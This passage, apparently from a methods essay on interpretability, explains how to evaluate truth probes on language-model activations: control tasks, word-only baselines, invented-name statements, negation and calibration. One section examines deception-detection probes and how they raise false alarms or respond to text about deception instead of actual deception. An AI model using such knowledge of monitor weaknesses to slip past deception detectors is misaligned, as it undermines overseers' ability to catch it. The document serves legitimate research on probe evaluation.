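The opening case is harder to dismiss as misuse, because the question mark is the last token of the text and the usual method is to score the last token. The probe gives the wrong label there because the text ends differently from the training statements. A defender could restrict the probe to bare statements that end in a period, but that would exclude most of the text people want to check.

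### From a display to a measurement

A few examples can't show how common an error is. Six of the seven city texts have words that lead up to a claim, and the mean-difference probe labels such words in five of them. If the six were a random sample, a 95% interval for the share of affected texts would run from 44% to 97% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). But they probably aren't random, since authors tend to choose examples that make a point. Heimersheim says the samples in the post are "lightly cherry picked".

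A count over many texts would be easy, because the city dataset of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad has 5,500 true and false statements. The researcher first fixes the layer, the weights and the cutoffs for abstention, using only training and calibration data. The researcher then places held-out statements in several settings, such as alone, after another sentence and before "Is this correct?", and records each token's word class (article, preposition, verb, punctuation and so on) and position relative to the claim. For each combination of word class and position, the researcher reports the shares of "true" labels, "false" labels and abstentions.

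The position determines what counts as an error.

| Position | Example | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Before the claim is complete | "in" in "The city of Riga is in" | any committed label |
| At the word that completes it | "Latvia" | a label that contradicts the claim |
| After the claim | ".", or "this" in "Is this correct?" | a label that contradicts the claim |
| In a text with no claim | any word | any committed label |

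Abstaining after a claim is a missed opportunity rather than a false label, so it needs a separate column in the results.

Marking the position takes care. If a tokenizer splits "Nigeria" into "Niger" and "ia", the text names a different country until the second token. *Try training token-level probes* gives another example, a sentence about the number of chambers in the human heart, in which a wrong number isn't recognisably wrong until the word "chambers" follows. When a text contains several claims, each token needs a position relative to each claim.

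The number of tokens can greatly exaggerate the amount of evidence. All affirmative statements in the city dataset follow the pattern "The city of … is located in …", so the activations at "The", "city" and "of" are the same in every statement that opens a text. Scoring "of" in thousands of these statements gives only one observation, and the share of committed labels can only be 0% or 100%. At "in", there is one observation per city. Even a large sample of cities covers only one sentence pattern, so the test set needs other patterns.

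The intervals have to allow for correlation between words from the same text and between texts about the same city. A simple way is to bootstrap by city, which means drawing cities at random with replacement, keeping all texts about a drawn city together, recomputing the share of function words at which the probe commits, and repeating this many times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The correlation can make a large difference. For example, suppose the probe commits at 60% of 1,000 function words, five from each of 200 texts. Treating the words as independent gives an interval of about ±3.0 percentage points. If commitments within a text have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 words give only as much information as about 333 independent ones, and the interval grows to ±5.3 points.

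The share of function words at which a probe assigns a truth value also needs to be compared with the share of final periods at which it does so. A probe that assigns truth values at 60% of prepositions performs badly if it also does so at 95% of final periods, and worse if it does so at only 65% of them, because it then hardly distinguishes finished claims from unfinished ones.

For words after the claim, the researcher can also compare scores within pairs of texts that differ only in the country. Suppose the probe labels 96% of question marks "true" after true claims and 84% after false ones. These labels barely distinguish true claims from false ones, but the underlying scores may do better. If the question mark scores higher in the true version in about half of the pairs, its score has little to do with the claim. If it scores higher in almost all of them, the activation contains something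 related to the claim, perhaps its truth or only how closely the city and the country are associated.

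## Control tasks and word-identity baselines

Counting how often a probe assigns truth values to tokens like "in" and "?" doesn't show how much of each score comes from the token's identity. Researchers who trained probes for grammar had the same problem. Many words, such as "of", are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe can label them correctly from word identity alone, even if the activations contain no grammatical analysis.

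### Random labels fixed per word

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how well probes can memorise a label for each word. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags. If "run" is assigned "adjective", it keeps that label in every sentence, in both the training and the test data. The surrounding words give no clue to the label, so a probe can do well on this control task only by memorising each word's label. It can only guess the labels of test words that never occurred in training.

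Control-task selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

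The large network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Its high accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes, because it could have memorised most of them. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on real tags and makes memorising harder. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help.

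Many papers use a simpler control that shuffles the labels separately for each example. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), this shuffle reduced the average accuracy of three-way classification probes to 33.2%, which is chance. After the shuffle, no word has a fixed label that carries over from training to test, so even a probe that memorises every word scores at chance. The shuffle can reveal errors such as test data leaking into training, but it doesn't measure how easily a probe memorises words.

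### Selectivity of a truth probe

Hewitt and Liang's control task needs changes before it works for a last-token truth probe. If every training statement ends in a period, the probe is trained on only one word type. The control task then gives every period the same random label, which the offset b can fit with 100% accuracy, so selectivity can't rise above zero.

Broadcast labels can also make a good probe's selectivity negative. In balanced pairs like the two Riga sentences, six of the eight tokens come before the claim is complete, and no probe can beat 50% on them. The best possible accuracy over all tokens is therefore (6·0.5 + 2·1)/8, or 62.5%. A probe that memorises every word gets 100% on the control task, so its selectivity is −37.5 points even if it classifies every token correctly once the claim is complete.

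A linear probe can realistically memorise that much. With 4,096 numbers per activation and an offset, it can fit any true/false labelling of up to 4,097 activations, provided they are affinely independent (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). The control task is harder because activations of the same word vary with context, but statements built on one template may use only a few hundred different words.

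A researcher can avoid both problems by assigning random labels according to the word that completes the claim, while still training the probe at the final token. For example, every statement ending in "Latvia" might be labelled "true" and every one ending in "Estonia" labelled "false". Selectivity then measures how easily the probe memorises countries.

Even this version can't show whether the real truth probe relies on a word's identity. Suppose every answer in a dataset ends in a question mark or a period, and 80% of those with a question mark are false while 80% of those with a period are true. A linear probe with a strong penalty on large weights learns only the final mark. It gets 80% on the real task but perhaps 52% on the control task, because the final mark barely helps predict thousands of random labels assigned to other words. Its selectivity is 28 points, although it has learned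 nothing about truth.

The real probe used the correlation between question marks and falsehood, which random labels remove. Assigning one random label to each of the two final punctuation marks wouldn't help either. Any reasonable probe can learn two labels, so selectivity would be low whether the probe tracks truth or punctuation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of AI models, recommends reporting control tasks. It treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The question-mark probe is a counterexample if the property is truth. Hewitt and Liang themselves are more careful and present selectivity as a way to interpret a probe's accuracy in light of its capacity to memorise.

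### Disputes about the method

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the control task because it gives each word one fixed label and chooses that label at random. Fixed labels remove ambiguity, so "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in real English it can be either. Because the labels are also random, no method can beat a lookup table, and the task hardly resembles language. Pimentel and colleagues also question penalising a probe for memorising, since learning words is part of learning a language. They would choose the most accurate probe available because it gives the tightest estimate of the information in the activations.

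Memorising word identities is harder to defend in a truth probe than in a part-of-speech probe. A part-of-speech probe that memorises "of" as a preposition has learned a fact about the word. A question mark isn't itself false, so a truth probe that memorises it as "false" has learned something about its dataset instead.

Pimentel and colleagues propose a "control function" as an alternative. It keeps the real labels and replaces each activation with something that depends only on the word, such as a fixed vector. The gain is the reduction in uncertainty about the label T when the probe gets the full activation R instead of the word W:

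gain = H(T | W) − H(T | R)

H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the question-mark example, a probe given only the final mark also reaches 80%, so the gain is zero, which exposes the problem. The control function works here because it preserves the real correlation.

For part-of-speech tags, the gains were small. In English, 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the tag remained with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, and 0.23 bits remained with BERT, whose activations depend on context. BERT beat fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish the gain was −0.13 bits, although the true gain can't be negative because BERT's activations also reveal the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the difficulty of estimating these quantities from limited data. A small gap between a truth probe and a word-only baseline could likewise mean that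 the truth probe had too few training examples.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the dispute matters less than it seems. If selectivity is measured with cross-entropy (the usual training loss) instead of accuracy, it estimates the same quantity as the gain. The errors of the two estimates differ only by terms that don't matter for choosing a probe. Their derivation assumes perfect randomisation, meaning that the random labels are unrelated to the activations and the randomised activations are unrelated to the real labels.

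Controls based on words violate both assumptions. Hewitt and Liang's random labels depend on the word, which can largely be recovered from the activation, and a fixed vector for "?" still predicts falsehood in the example. The same probe can therefore have a selectivity of 28 points and no gain. Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two criteria over more than 10,000 probe settings and report that they "highly agree", but the rank correlations were only 0.16 for English, 0.14 for Spanish and 0.09 for French. They point out that the correlations are similar between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion. Those are low too, so the choice of measure can change which probe looks best.

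The control task can also contradict another common check, training the same probe on a model with random weights. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran both checks on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a prefix that gets the model to output the tag itself.

| Method | Real tags (%) | Random tags fixed per word (%) | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 (%) |
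|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 |
| Network with hidden layer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity (19.80 points) and logistic regression the highest (40.81). But on the untrained model, prompting barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it learns the least on its own. Accuracy on the random tags also fell when Li and colleagues switched to the untrained model, from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. If a truth probe is more selective at layer 20 than at layer 13, that may be because word identity is harder to extract there.

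### Classifiers that get only the words

A more direct check is to train a classifier on the text without any language model and compare its accuracy with the probe's. The simplest version learns a weight for each word, then adds up the weights of all the words in the text, plus an offset. It can use negations, question marks and any other words or punctuation more common in false statements.

Some datasets make it impossible for such a classifier to label every statement correctly. Suppose a dataset pairs both Riga and Tallinn with both Latvia and Estonia, giving four statements. The two true statements together contain each city and each country once, and so do the two false ones. The scores of the true statements therefore have the same total as the scores of the false ones, so the classifier can't give both true statements positive scores and both false statements negative scores. A probe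 that labels all four correctly must use some link between the city and the country, though that link could be how familiar the pairing is rather than whether the statement is true.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) ran a stronger version of this baseline on Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets. The classifiers used single words, pairs of neighbouring words and short strings of letters. Their accuracy was 46% on statements about cities, 45% on negated ones and 65% on Spanish–English translations, with chance at about 50%. On the two datasets that compare numbers, it was 99% and 97%. A probe trained and tested on number comparisons can therefore beat this baseline by at most three percentage points.

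The wording probably predicts truth there because a number word is informative by itself. If all the numbers come from a limited range, "larger than" statements that end with one of the lowest are usually true, and "smaller than" statements that do are usually false. A classifier trained on the words of "larger than" statements scored 0% on "smaller than" ones. Marks and Tegmark's mean-difference probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 7% on the same transfer. Like the word classifier, it separated true from false statements almost perfectly but gave them the wrong labels. It may also have followed the number words, or it may have followed which number the model represents as larger.

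Other transfers favor the probes. Classifiers trained on number comparisons and tested on translations scored 49%, while the probes scored 97%. After training on plain and negated city statements and testing on negated translations, the figures were 50% for words and 96–99% for probes. Garg expresses such gaps as the share of the possible improvement that the probe achieves:

(probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline) = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

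So wording learned from the training statements can't explain these results, but proxies that come from the language model itself, such as how likely a statement is as text, still could. Garg's comparison also covers only last-token scores, not scores at "the" or "in".

A small accuracy gap between a probe and a word-based baseline doesn't prove that the probe relies on words. Garg found that wording alone predicts a chatbot user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status with 92–98% accuracy in conversations written to reveal these attributes. Published probes reach 94–98%. The model may well represent the attributes, but we can't tell from these conversations, even with a better probe. New test data might help. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-statistics classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than an activation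 probe on separate evaluation datasets.

### Input embeddings

An embedding baseline trains the probe on the vectors that enter the model's first layer. In models like Llama, each of these vectors depends only on its token, so the baseline tests whether a single token's identity is enough to predict the label. The baseline is useless for last-token probes on statements that all end in a period. Every input is then the same vector, so accuracy on balanced data is exactly 50%, and any probe on later layers that scores above chance will beat it.

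An embedding probe becomes an informative baseline when the final tokens differ or when the truth probe is trained on all tokens. The embedding probe gives every "?" the same score. If the truth probe does no better at question marks, its labels there may come entirely from the identity of the token.

A more direct check uses the finished probe's scores and needs no retraining. The researcher calculates how much of the variance in z at function words comes from differences between words. Suppose half of these tokens are words that average +3 and half are words that average −3, with a variance of 1 within each word. The variance between words is 9 and the total variance is 10, so word identity accounts for 90%. The labels are then untrustworthy, although the remaining 10% may still separate true claims from false ones.

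### Position

A baseline that uses only a token's position shows when length or word order could be serving as a proxy for truth. If true answers have 10 tokens and false ones have 15, every token from the eleventh onward belongs to a false answer. At the final token, position equals length, so this baseline would be 100% accurate. The same accuracy from a probe trained on activations would not be evidence of a truth direction.

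The effect of a word's position can also be mistaken for the effect of its identity. "The" often opens a sentence, so a high score at "The" may be due to its being the first word. Comparing scores for "the" early and late in a text helps to separate the two effects.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to this problem, for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state into another run of the model will produce the right answer. One control gives each position a fixed random label, following Hewitt and Liang. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its true success rate. A probe can learn the shuffled labels only by predicting that rate, so any better performance from a probe trained on the real labels must come from differences between states at the same position.

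The same shuffle would work for words in a truth dataset. The researcher would exchange truth labels only among tokens of the same word, so 80% of question marks would still be labeled false. A probe trained on the shuffled labels would still get 80% at question marks, and the real probe would have to beat that. This shuffle keeps the correlation between words and labels that ordinary control tasks destroy, and it gives both probes the full activations. The real probe could still score higher by using a different word, such as a "not" earlier in the sentence, so the researcher would also have to compare it with the word-count baseline.

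### Untrained models

A model with random weights has learned no facts, but its activations still mix information about the words and their order. A truth probe that scores above chance on such a model must be using patterns in the text. This baseline covers proxies that depend on combinations of words and positions, which single-token embeddings do not capture. If the probe scores nearly as well on the random model as on the trained one, its accuracy may depend little on anything the trained model learned.

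A probe's accuracy on a randomised model depends on how much of the model is random. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A linear probe for part of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on this model and 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer, so accuracy alone showed almost no benefit from training. Selectivity was 20.6 for the partly random model and 31.4 for the trained layer, from which they concluded that the probe relied less on word identity in the trained layer. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, and their probes' accuracy fell by half or more.

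A large gap between the trained and untrained models isn't conclusive either. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the network with a hidden layer learned 69.58% of the random word labels on trained GPT-2 but only 45.71% on the untrained model. Training apparently made the words easier to identify. A truth probe that responds to "?" could do much better on a trained model without using anything the model represents about the claim. Keeping the trained embeddings in the untrained model makes the comparison stricter, because the words start out equally easy to tell apart in both models.

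## Statements that have no truth value as a test

Word-only baselines show how much of a probe's accuracy could come from wording. Another check is to run a trained probe on statements it shouldn't label either true or false. If it confidently labels them anyway, its scores must depend at least partly on something other than truth.

### Abstention selectivity

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use "selectivity" for the requirement that a probe not assign "true" or "false" where truth is absent or undefined. They list Hewitt and Liang's control task as a similar concept, but control-task selectivity compares probes trained on real labels with probes trained on random ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's selectivity depends only on when a single trained probe declines to give a label.

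A probe can be selective on a control task and still assign truth values to statements that have none. The hypothetical probe that learned only the final punctuation mark had a control-task selectivity of 28 points. But it would call "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." true because the sentence ends in a period, even though neither place exists.

Whether a statement counts as neither true nor false depends on the model's knowledge, not on the world. A statement is true if the model's knowledge supports it beyond some threshold, and false if that knowledge supports its negation beyond another. If the knowledge meets neither threshold, the statement is neither. Even a statement about a real city could therefore be neither, if the city never appeared in the training data.

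### Invented cities, drugs and words

Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names that no model could have learned about. They combined these with real facts from a geographical database, a drug database and a dictionary.

| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of a neither statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." |
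| Drug indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia." |
| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging." |

Roughly half the statements in each group contain "not".

To make the new names look plausible, a program built them from overlapping groups of letters found in real names. The groups had three letters for most names and two for countries. The program drew one group after another, and the chance of moving from group i to group j was the number of times j follows i in the real names, divided by the number of times anything follows i.

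Some of the generated names were real or nearly real. Of 500 generated city names, 310 had no match in the geographical database. A web search then removed names that differed from a real city's by one or two letters, which left 219. For drugs, a program that recognises chemical names and another web search reduced 500 names to 243. The invented words had to be absent from several English word lists.

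The tests used 16 open models with 3.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Seven are default models, and nine were trained further for chat, two of them on biomedical text. All date from 2024, and the results may not hold for much larger or newer models.

### One score for three classes

Accuracy on true and false statements can't show whether a probe abstains when it should. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore use the multiclass Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for random ones. Let s be the number of statements and c the number that the probe labels correctly. For each class k, let t_k be the number of statements that belong to it and p_k the number that the probe puts there. Then

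MCC = (c·s − Σ p_k·t_k) / √((s² − Σ p_k²)(s² − Σ t_k²))

Suppose a probe that never abstains is tested on 100 true statements, 100 false ones and 60 that are neither. It labels all the true and false statements correctly, and it calls 30 of the other 60 true and 30 false. Then c = 200 and s = 260, and the probe puts 130 statements in each of the two classes it uses.

- Numerator: 200·260 − (130·100 + 130·100 + 0·60) = 26,000
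- Denominator: √((67,600 − 33,800)(67,600 − 23,600)) ≈ 38,564

The MCC is about 0.67, although accuracy on the true and false statements alone is 100%.

A probe that abstains on all 60 neither statements but mislabels 28 of the true ones and 28 of the false ones also has an MCC of 0.67. Because very different probes can get the same score, a middling MCC has to be read together with the counts used to compute it.

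For a probe that never abstains and splits the neither statements evenly, the formula becomes much simpler. With T true, T false and N neither statements, and an accuracy of a on the true and false ones (the same for both),

MCC = (2a − 1) / √(1 + 2N/T)

With a = 1 and the proportions in the full datasets, this gives 0.66 for cities, 0.77 for drugs and 0.51 for words. The word dataset has the most neither statements, so never abstaining lowers a probe's score most there. A lower score on that dataset doesn't by itself mean the probe is worse at judging word definitions.

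### Results for two-class probes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested three kinds of probe trained only on the last tokens of true and false statements: mean-difference, truth-and-polarity, and supervised-PCA. The truth-and-polarity probe finds one direction for truth and another for whether the statement contains a negation, then applies logistic regression to the two scores. The supervised-PCA probe reduces the activation to a few leading directions before logistic regression. Each probe has a conformal region, and when a probe abstains, its answer counts as "neither".

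These MCC values are for Llama-3-8B, the model in the opening case. Each comes from the best layer in that setting, so the values are somewhat inflated.

| Probe | Cities, last token | Cities, every token | Drugs, last token | Drugs, every token | Words, last token | Words, every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Truth and polarity | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
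| Supervised PCA | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

Over all 16 models, the mean-difference probe averages 0.68 for cities and 0.55 for drugs at the last token, and about 0.4 for words. According to the simplified formula, a probe that never abstains would get similar scores if its accuracy on true and false statements were about 100% for cities, 85% for drugs and 90% for words, though other combinations of errors could produce the same scores. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that all three kinds of probe often confidently label "neither" statements as true or false. For the mean-difference probe on Llama-3-8B, most of the "neither" statements about cities fall inside the conformal region.

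The activations contain the information needed to do better. The last-token support vector machines with a third class for neither statements score between 0.95 and 0.99 for cities. Some models can also recognise neither statements when asked. The chat version of Qwen2.5-14B scores 0.82 on cities when choosing from a list of answers that includes "neither", compared with 0.73 for its mean-difference probe. The two-class probes probably miss the difference because they aren't trained to detect it.

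Part of the failure may also come from the conformal rule, which leaves about a tenth of the calibration statements on the wrong side of its cutoff. If the probe gets exactly 90% of those statements right, the cutoff is zero. The probe then labels every statement "true" or "false" by the sign of its score and can't abstain, however the model represents invented places.

Even a nearly perfect probe abstains on about 10% of the real statements, those closest to the boundary, so abstaining on 10% of neither statements would not show that it can tell the two kinds apart. It would be fairer to compare the two abstention rates at several coverage levels instead of only at 90%.

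### When every token gets a score

When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad scored each statement by its highest-scoring token, the average MCC for cities over the 16 models fell from 0.68 to 0.08 for the mean-difference probe and from 0.72 to 0.27 for supervised PCA. For the truth-and-polarity probe, it fell only slightly on the seven default models (0.59 to 0.54) but sharply on the nine chat models (0.73 to 0.09).

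Many of the new scores are exactly 0, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.00. A probe gets this result when it gives every statement the same label, and function words could be the reason. Nearly all city statements start with "The city of", so if one of these tokens has a higher score than any later token, it determines the label. These opening tokens also get the same scores in real statements and "neither" statements, so testing on "neither" statements adds no information about them.

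The support vector machines also do worse when every token gets a score. For Llama-3-8B, their MCC falls from 0.84 to 0.48 for drugs and from 0.90 to 0.65 for words, whereas the multiple-instance probe's MCC hardly changes.

### Reasonable guesses and unfamiliar words

A model might rate "Staakess is located in Marbate" as more likely false than true, because a city lies in only one country and a claim that places an unknown city in a randomly chosen country is probably false. For the same reason, it might rate the sentence with "not" as more likely true. Whether the statement still counts as neither true nor false depends on the thresholds, which the definition doesn't fix.

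The city dataset has 876 affirmative and 876 negated "neither" statements, so a probe that picked up these reasonable guesses would split them evenly between "true" and "false". The MCC would not distinguish it from a probe that labels them arbitrarily, but reporting results for affirmative and negated statements separately would. Base rates can't explain why a probe would call both "Staakess is located in Marbate" and its negation true.

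A probe could also pass this test without tracking truth. Invented names are rare strings, so a probe that detects unfamiliar words could abstain correctly on statements that contain them. The letters alone would give it little help, though. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard et al., 2025, co-written by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad) compared how often pairs of neighbouring letters occur in invented and real names, and found nearly the same frequencies.

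A language model has seen the real names in text, but not the made-up ones. For drugs, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad widened this gap by removing real pairs if the drug or the disease was missing from large collections of text. Familiarity should therefore separate "neither" statements from true and false ones almost perfectly.

A probe with a third class could even memorise particular names. The 219 invented cities appear in 876 affirmative statements, an average of four per city. The training and test sets never share a city-country pair, but they can share a city. Staakess, for instance, appears with both Marbate and Soldovadago.

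Good results in a new domain don't rule out a familiarity detector either. Support vector machines trained on cities average 0.61 on the other two datasets, and those trained on words average 0.77. This transfer could reflect truth or familiarity, since invented names are unfamiliar in every domain.

Statements that combine real and invented names would help to tell the explanations apart. Riga's real location is good evidence against "The city of Riga is located in Marbate". If the model encodes that location, a probe that tracks truth should classify the statement as false, while one that detects unfamiliar words should abstain. Statements about real but rare names would also test this, provided the model answers questions about those names correctly.

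### Familiar fiction

Fiction provides statements that are neither true nor false but use names that do appear in models' training data. Dies and colleagues collected statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" (Bikini Bottom is the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob). They ran their experiment on 16 open models, using the same three topics.

They first trained a multiple-instance probe to separate true statements from false, invented and fictional ones, and from random vectors with the mean and variance of real activations. Then they changed the definition of truth by moving one kind of statement that is neither true nor false into the "true" class, and retrained the probe on the same activations. They call a model's representation of truth stable if the new boundary stays close to the old one and few statements change sides.

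Moving the invented statements changed up to 40% of the truth judgements, with the largest effect for word definitions, while moving the fictional ones changed at most 8.2%. Dies and colleagues conclude that stability depends more on the model's familiarity with the content than on linguistic form.

Group sizes could account for some of this gap. In the full word dataset, moving the 3,500 invented statements into the "true" class, alongside the 2,469 that Dies and colleagues count as true, would make them 59% of the enlarged class. Moving the 2,448 fictional statements instead would make them 50%. For cities, the shares are 39% and 20%. Moving equal numbers of each kind into the "true" class would show how much of the gap comes from familiarity.

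The experiment also retrains the probe with new labels, whereas abstention selectivity measures how often a fixed probe assigns a truth value. Still, invented and fictional statements behave so differently that a good result on one doesn't replace a test on the other.

### Calibration on ordinary text

Ordinary text contains many greetings, requests and questions, which don't have the form of a claim as invented and fictional statements do. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues included such text when they tested their 2025 deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger chat model from Meta. They set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of responses in chats unrelated to deception, and at that threshold it detected 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their tests.

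A false-alarm rate of 1% can be too high when deception is rare. If 100 in a million responses are deceptive, the probe catches 95 to 99 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is correct.

The probe gave far fewer alarms on unrelated chat, which led Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues to suggest that it partly detects text about deception rather than deception itself. It also reacted to honest confessions of earlier deception. A threshold that gives few false alarms on unrelated chat can therefore give many more on honest text about deception. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average −3 for unrelated chat and 0 for honest text about deception. A threshold that flags 1% of unrelated chat is then about −0.67, and 75% of the honest responses about deception exceed it.

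A truth probe needs two such thresholds, one for "true" and one for "false", because it can wrongly assign either label to text that makes no claim. Setting the thresholds on ordinary text also shows when the probe's direction is unsuitable. In the earlier example of a shift, true statements averaged +1 at the period and question marks averaged +3. If each group has a standard deviation of 1, the threshold for "true" must be about +5.3 to exclude 99% of question marks, and almost no true statement would score that high.

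The calibration set should contain several kinds of text, because a probe could handle any one kind correctly by following a simple cue.

| Text | Example | Familiar words | Form of a statement | Final period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." | no | yes | yes |
| Neutral sentence | "She put the cup on the table." | yes | yes | yes |
| Question | "Is Riga in Latvia?" | yes | no | no |
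| Command | "Close the window." | yes | no | yes |

If the set contained only questions, a probe could pass by abstaining at every question mark. Commands usually end in a period, as statements do, so they show whether a period alone triggers a label. But a probe could use their lack of the usual statement form as a cue to abstain. Neutral sentences have the form, punctuation and ordinary vocabulary of factual statements but contain nothing the model could check, so they would expose a probe that labels any normal-looking sentence true.

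A question like "Is Riga in Latvia?" also needs a counterpart that contains a false claim, such as "Is Riga in Estonia?", because the model can evaluate the claim inside the question.

An evaluation should report the false-label rate separately for each kind of text. In a set with 90% neutral sentences and 10% questions, an overall rate of 1% could mean no errors on the sentences and errors on 10% of the questions. Each kind also needs enough examples, because even if a probe makes no errors on 300 independent questions, the 95% upper confidence limit for its error rate is about 1%.

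## Test sets that oppose truth to other features

Text without a truth value can show that a probe responds to something other than truth, but often not what that is. To test whether the probe responds to a particular feature that correlates with truth in the training data, a researcher can build a test set where that correlation is reversed. A probe that tracks truth will still score true statements higher than false ones, while a probe that tracks the feature will score the false ones higher, and its AUROC will fall below 0.5, the chance level.

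### Scores below chance

A simple model helps with reading the results. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let f be +1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent. Suppose the probe's score is

z = a·t + c·f + noise

where a is the weight on truth, c is the weight on the feature, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If f always equals t, the average scores of true and false statements differ by 2(a + c). If f always equals −t, they differ by 2(a − c).

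| a (truth) | c (feature) | AUROC, feature goes with truth | AUROC, feature goes against truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.24 |

These three probes are indistinguishable on data like the training set. On the opposed set, a score of 0.50 is ambiguous, because the probe may give truth and the other feature equal weight or may detect neither in unfamiliar text. A score far below 0.5 is more informative, since a probe can only get the order backwards by responding to something that differs between the classes. A probe that scores above 0.5 may still rely partly on the other feature. The first probe scores 0.76, although a third of its training gap comes from that feature.

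A test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of t and f gives both weights. The weight a is half the difference between the average scores of true and false statements, and c is half the difference between the average scores of statements with and without the feature.

### Negation

The function word "not" reverses the truth value of a claim and changes little else. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used it to test Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probes, which they rebuilt for Meta's LLaMA 30b. They negated statements about science and companies, such as changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated statements were true. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, their short version of the paper, reports that five of six probes did worse than chance on them. Levinstein and Herrmann then added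 550 negated company statements and the affirmative science statements to the training data, but accuracy on the negated science statements was still poor.

Levinstein and Herrmann list several properties a probe might learn instead of truth, including "true and contains no negation". A probe that learned this would call every negated statement false and get about 50% of them right. A probe that does much worse on negated statements must be following a feature that is typical of true statements without "not" and of false statements with it, such as close association between the city and the country.

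Likelihood also swaps sides. Marks and Tegmark correlated the truth of each statement with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it.

| Topic | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | +0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish–English translations | +0.95 | −0.89 |

After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the statement false.

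Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on likelihood alone, using nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes were accurate on affirmative translations but worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability oppose each other. A good result on the negated sets is therefore some evidence that a probe isn't just following likelihood.

The outcome also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4–10, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, even where the probe was almost perfect on affirmative ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked well on both.

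The same paper compares two directions, one that separates true from false statements with or without "not", and one whose separation reverses when "not" appears. At layer 7, the reversing direction explains about 38% of the truth-related variance and the other about 9%. At layer 12, they explain about 33% each. The probe in the opening case uses the 13th layer of a closely related model, so it may well mix the two directions. *Truth is Universal*, which introduced the truth-and-polarity probe, reports that the probe separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

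### Typos, translations and fixed templates

A probe can also fail on altered text because the activations no longer separate true statements from false ones. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, checked for this by training new probes on each altered dataset instead of transferring old ones. They used ten models and over 2,000 probes, and altered the statements in five ways: adding typos, inserting stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, using the word order of Yoda from Star Wars, translating into French and Spanish, and negating.

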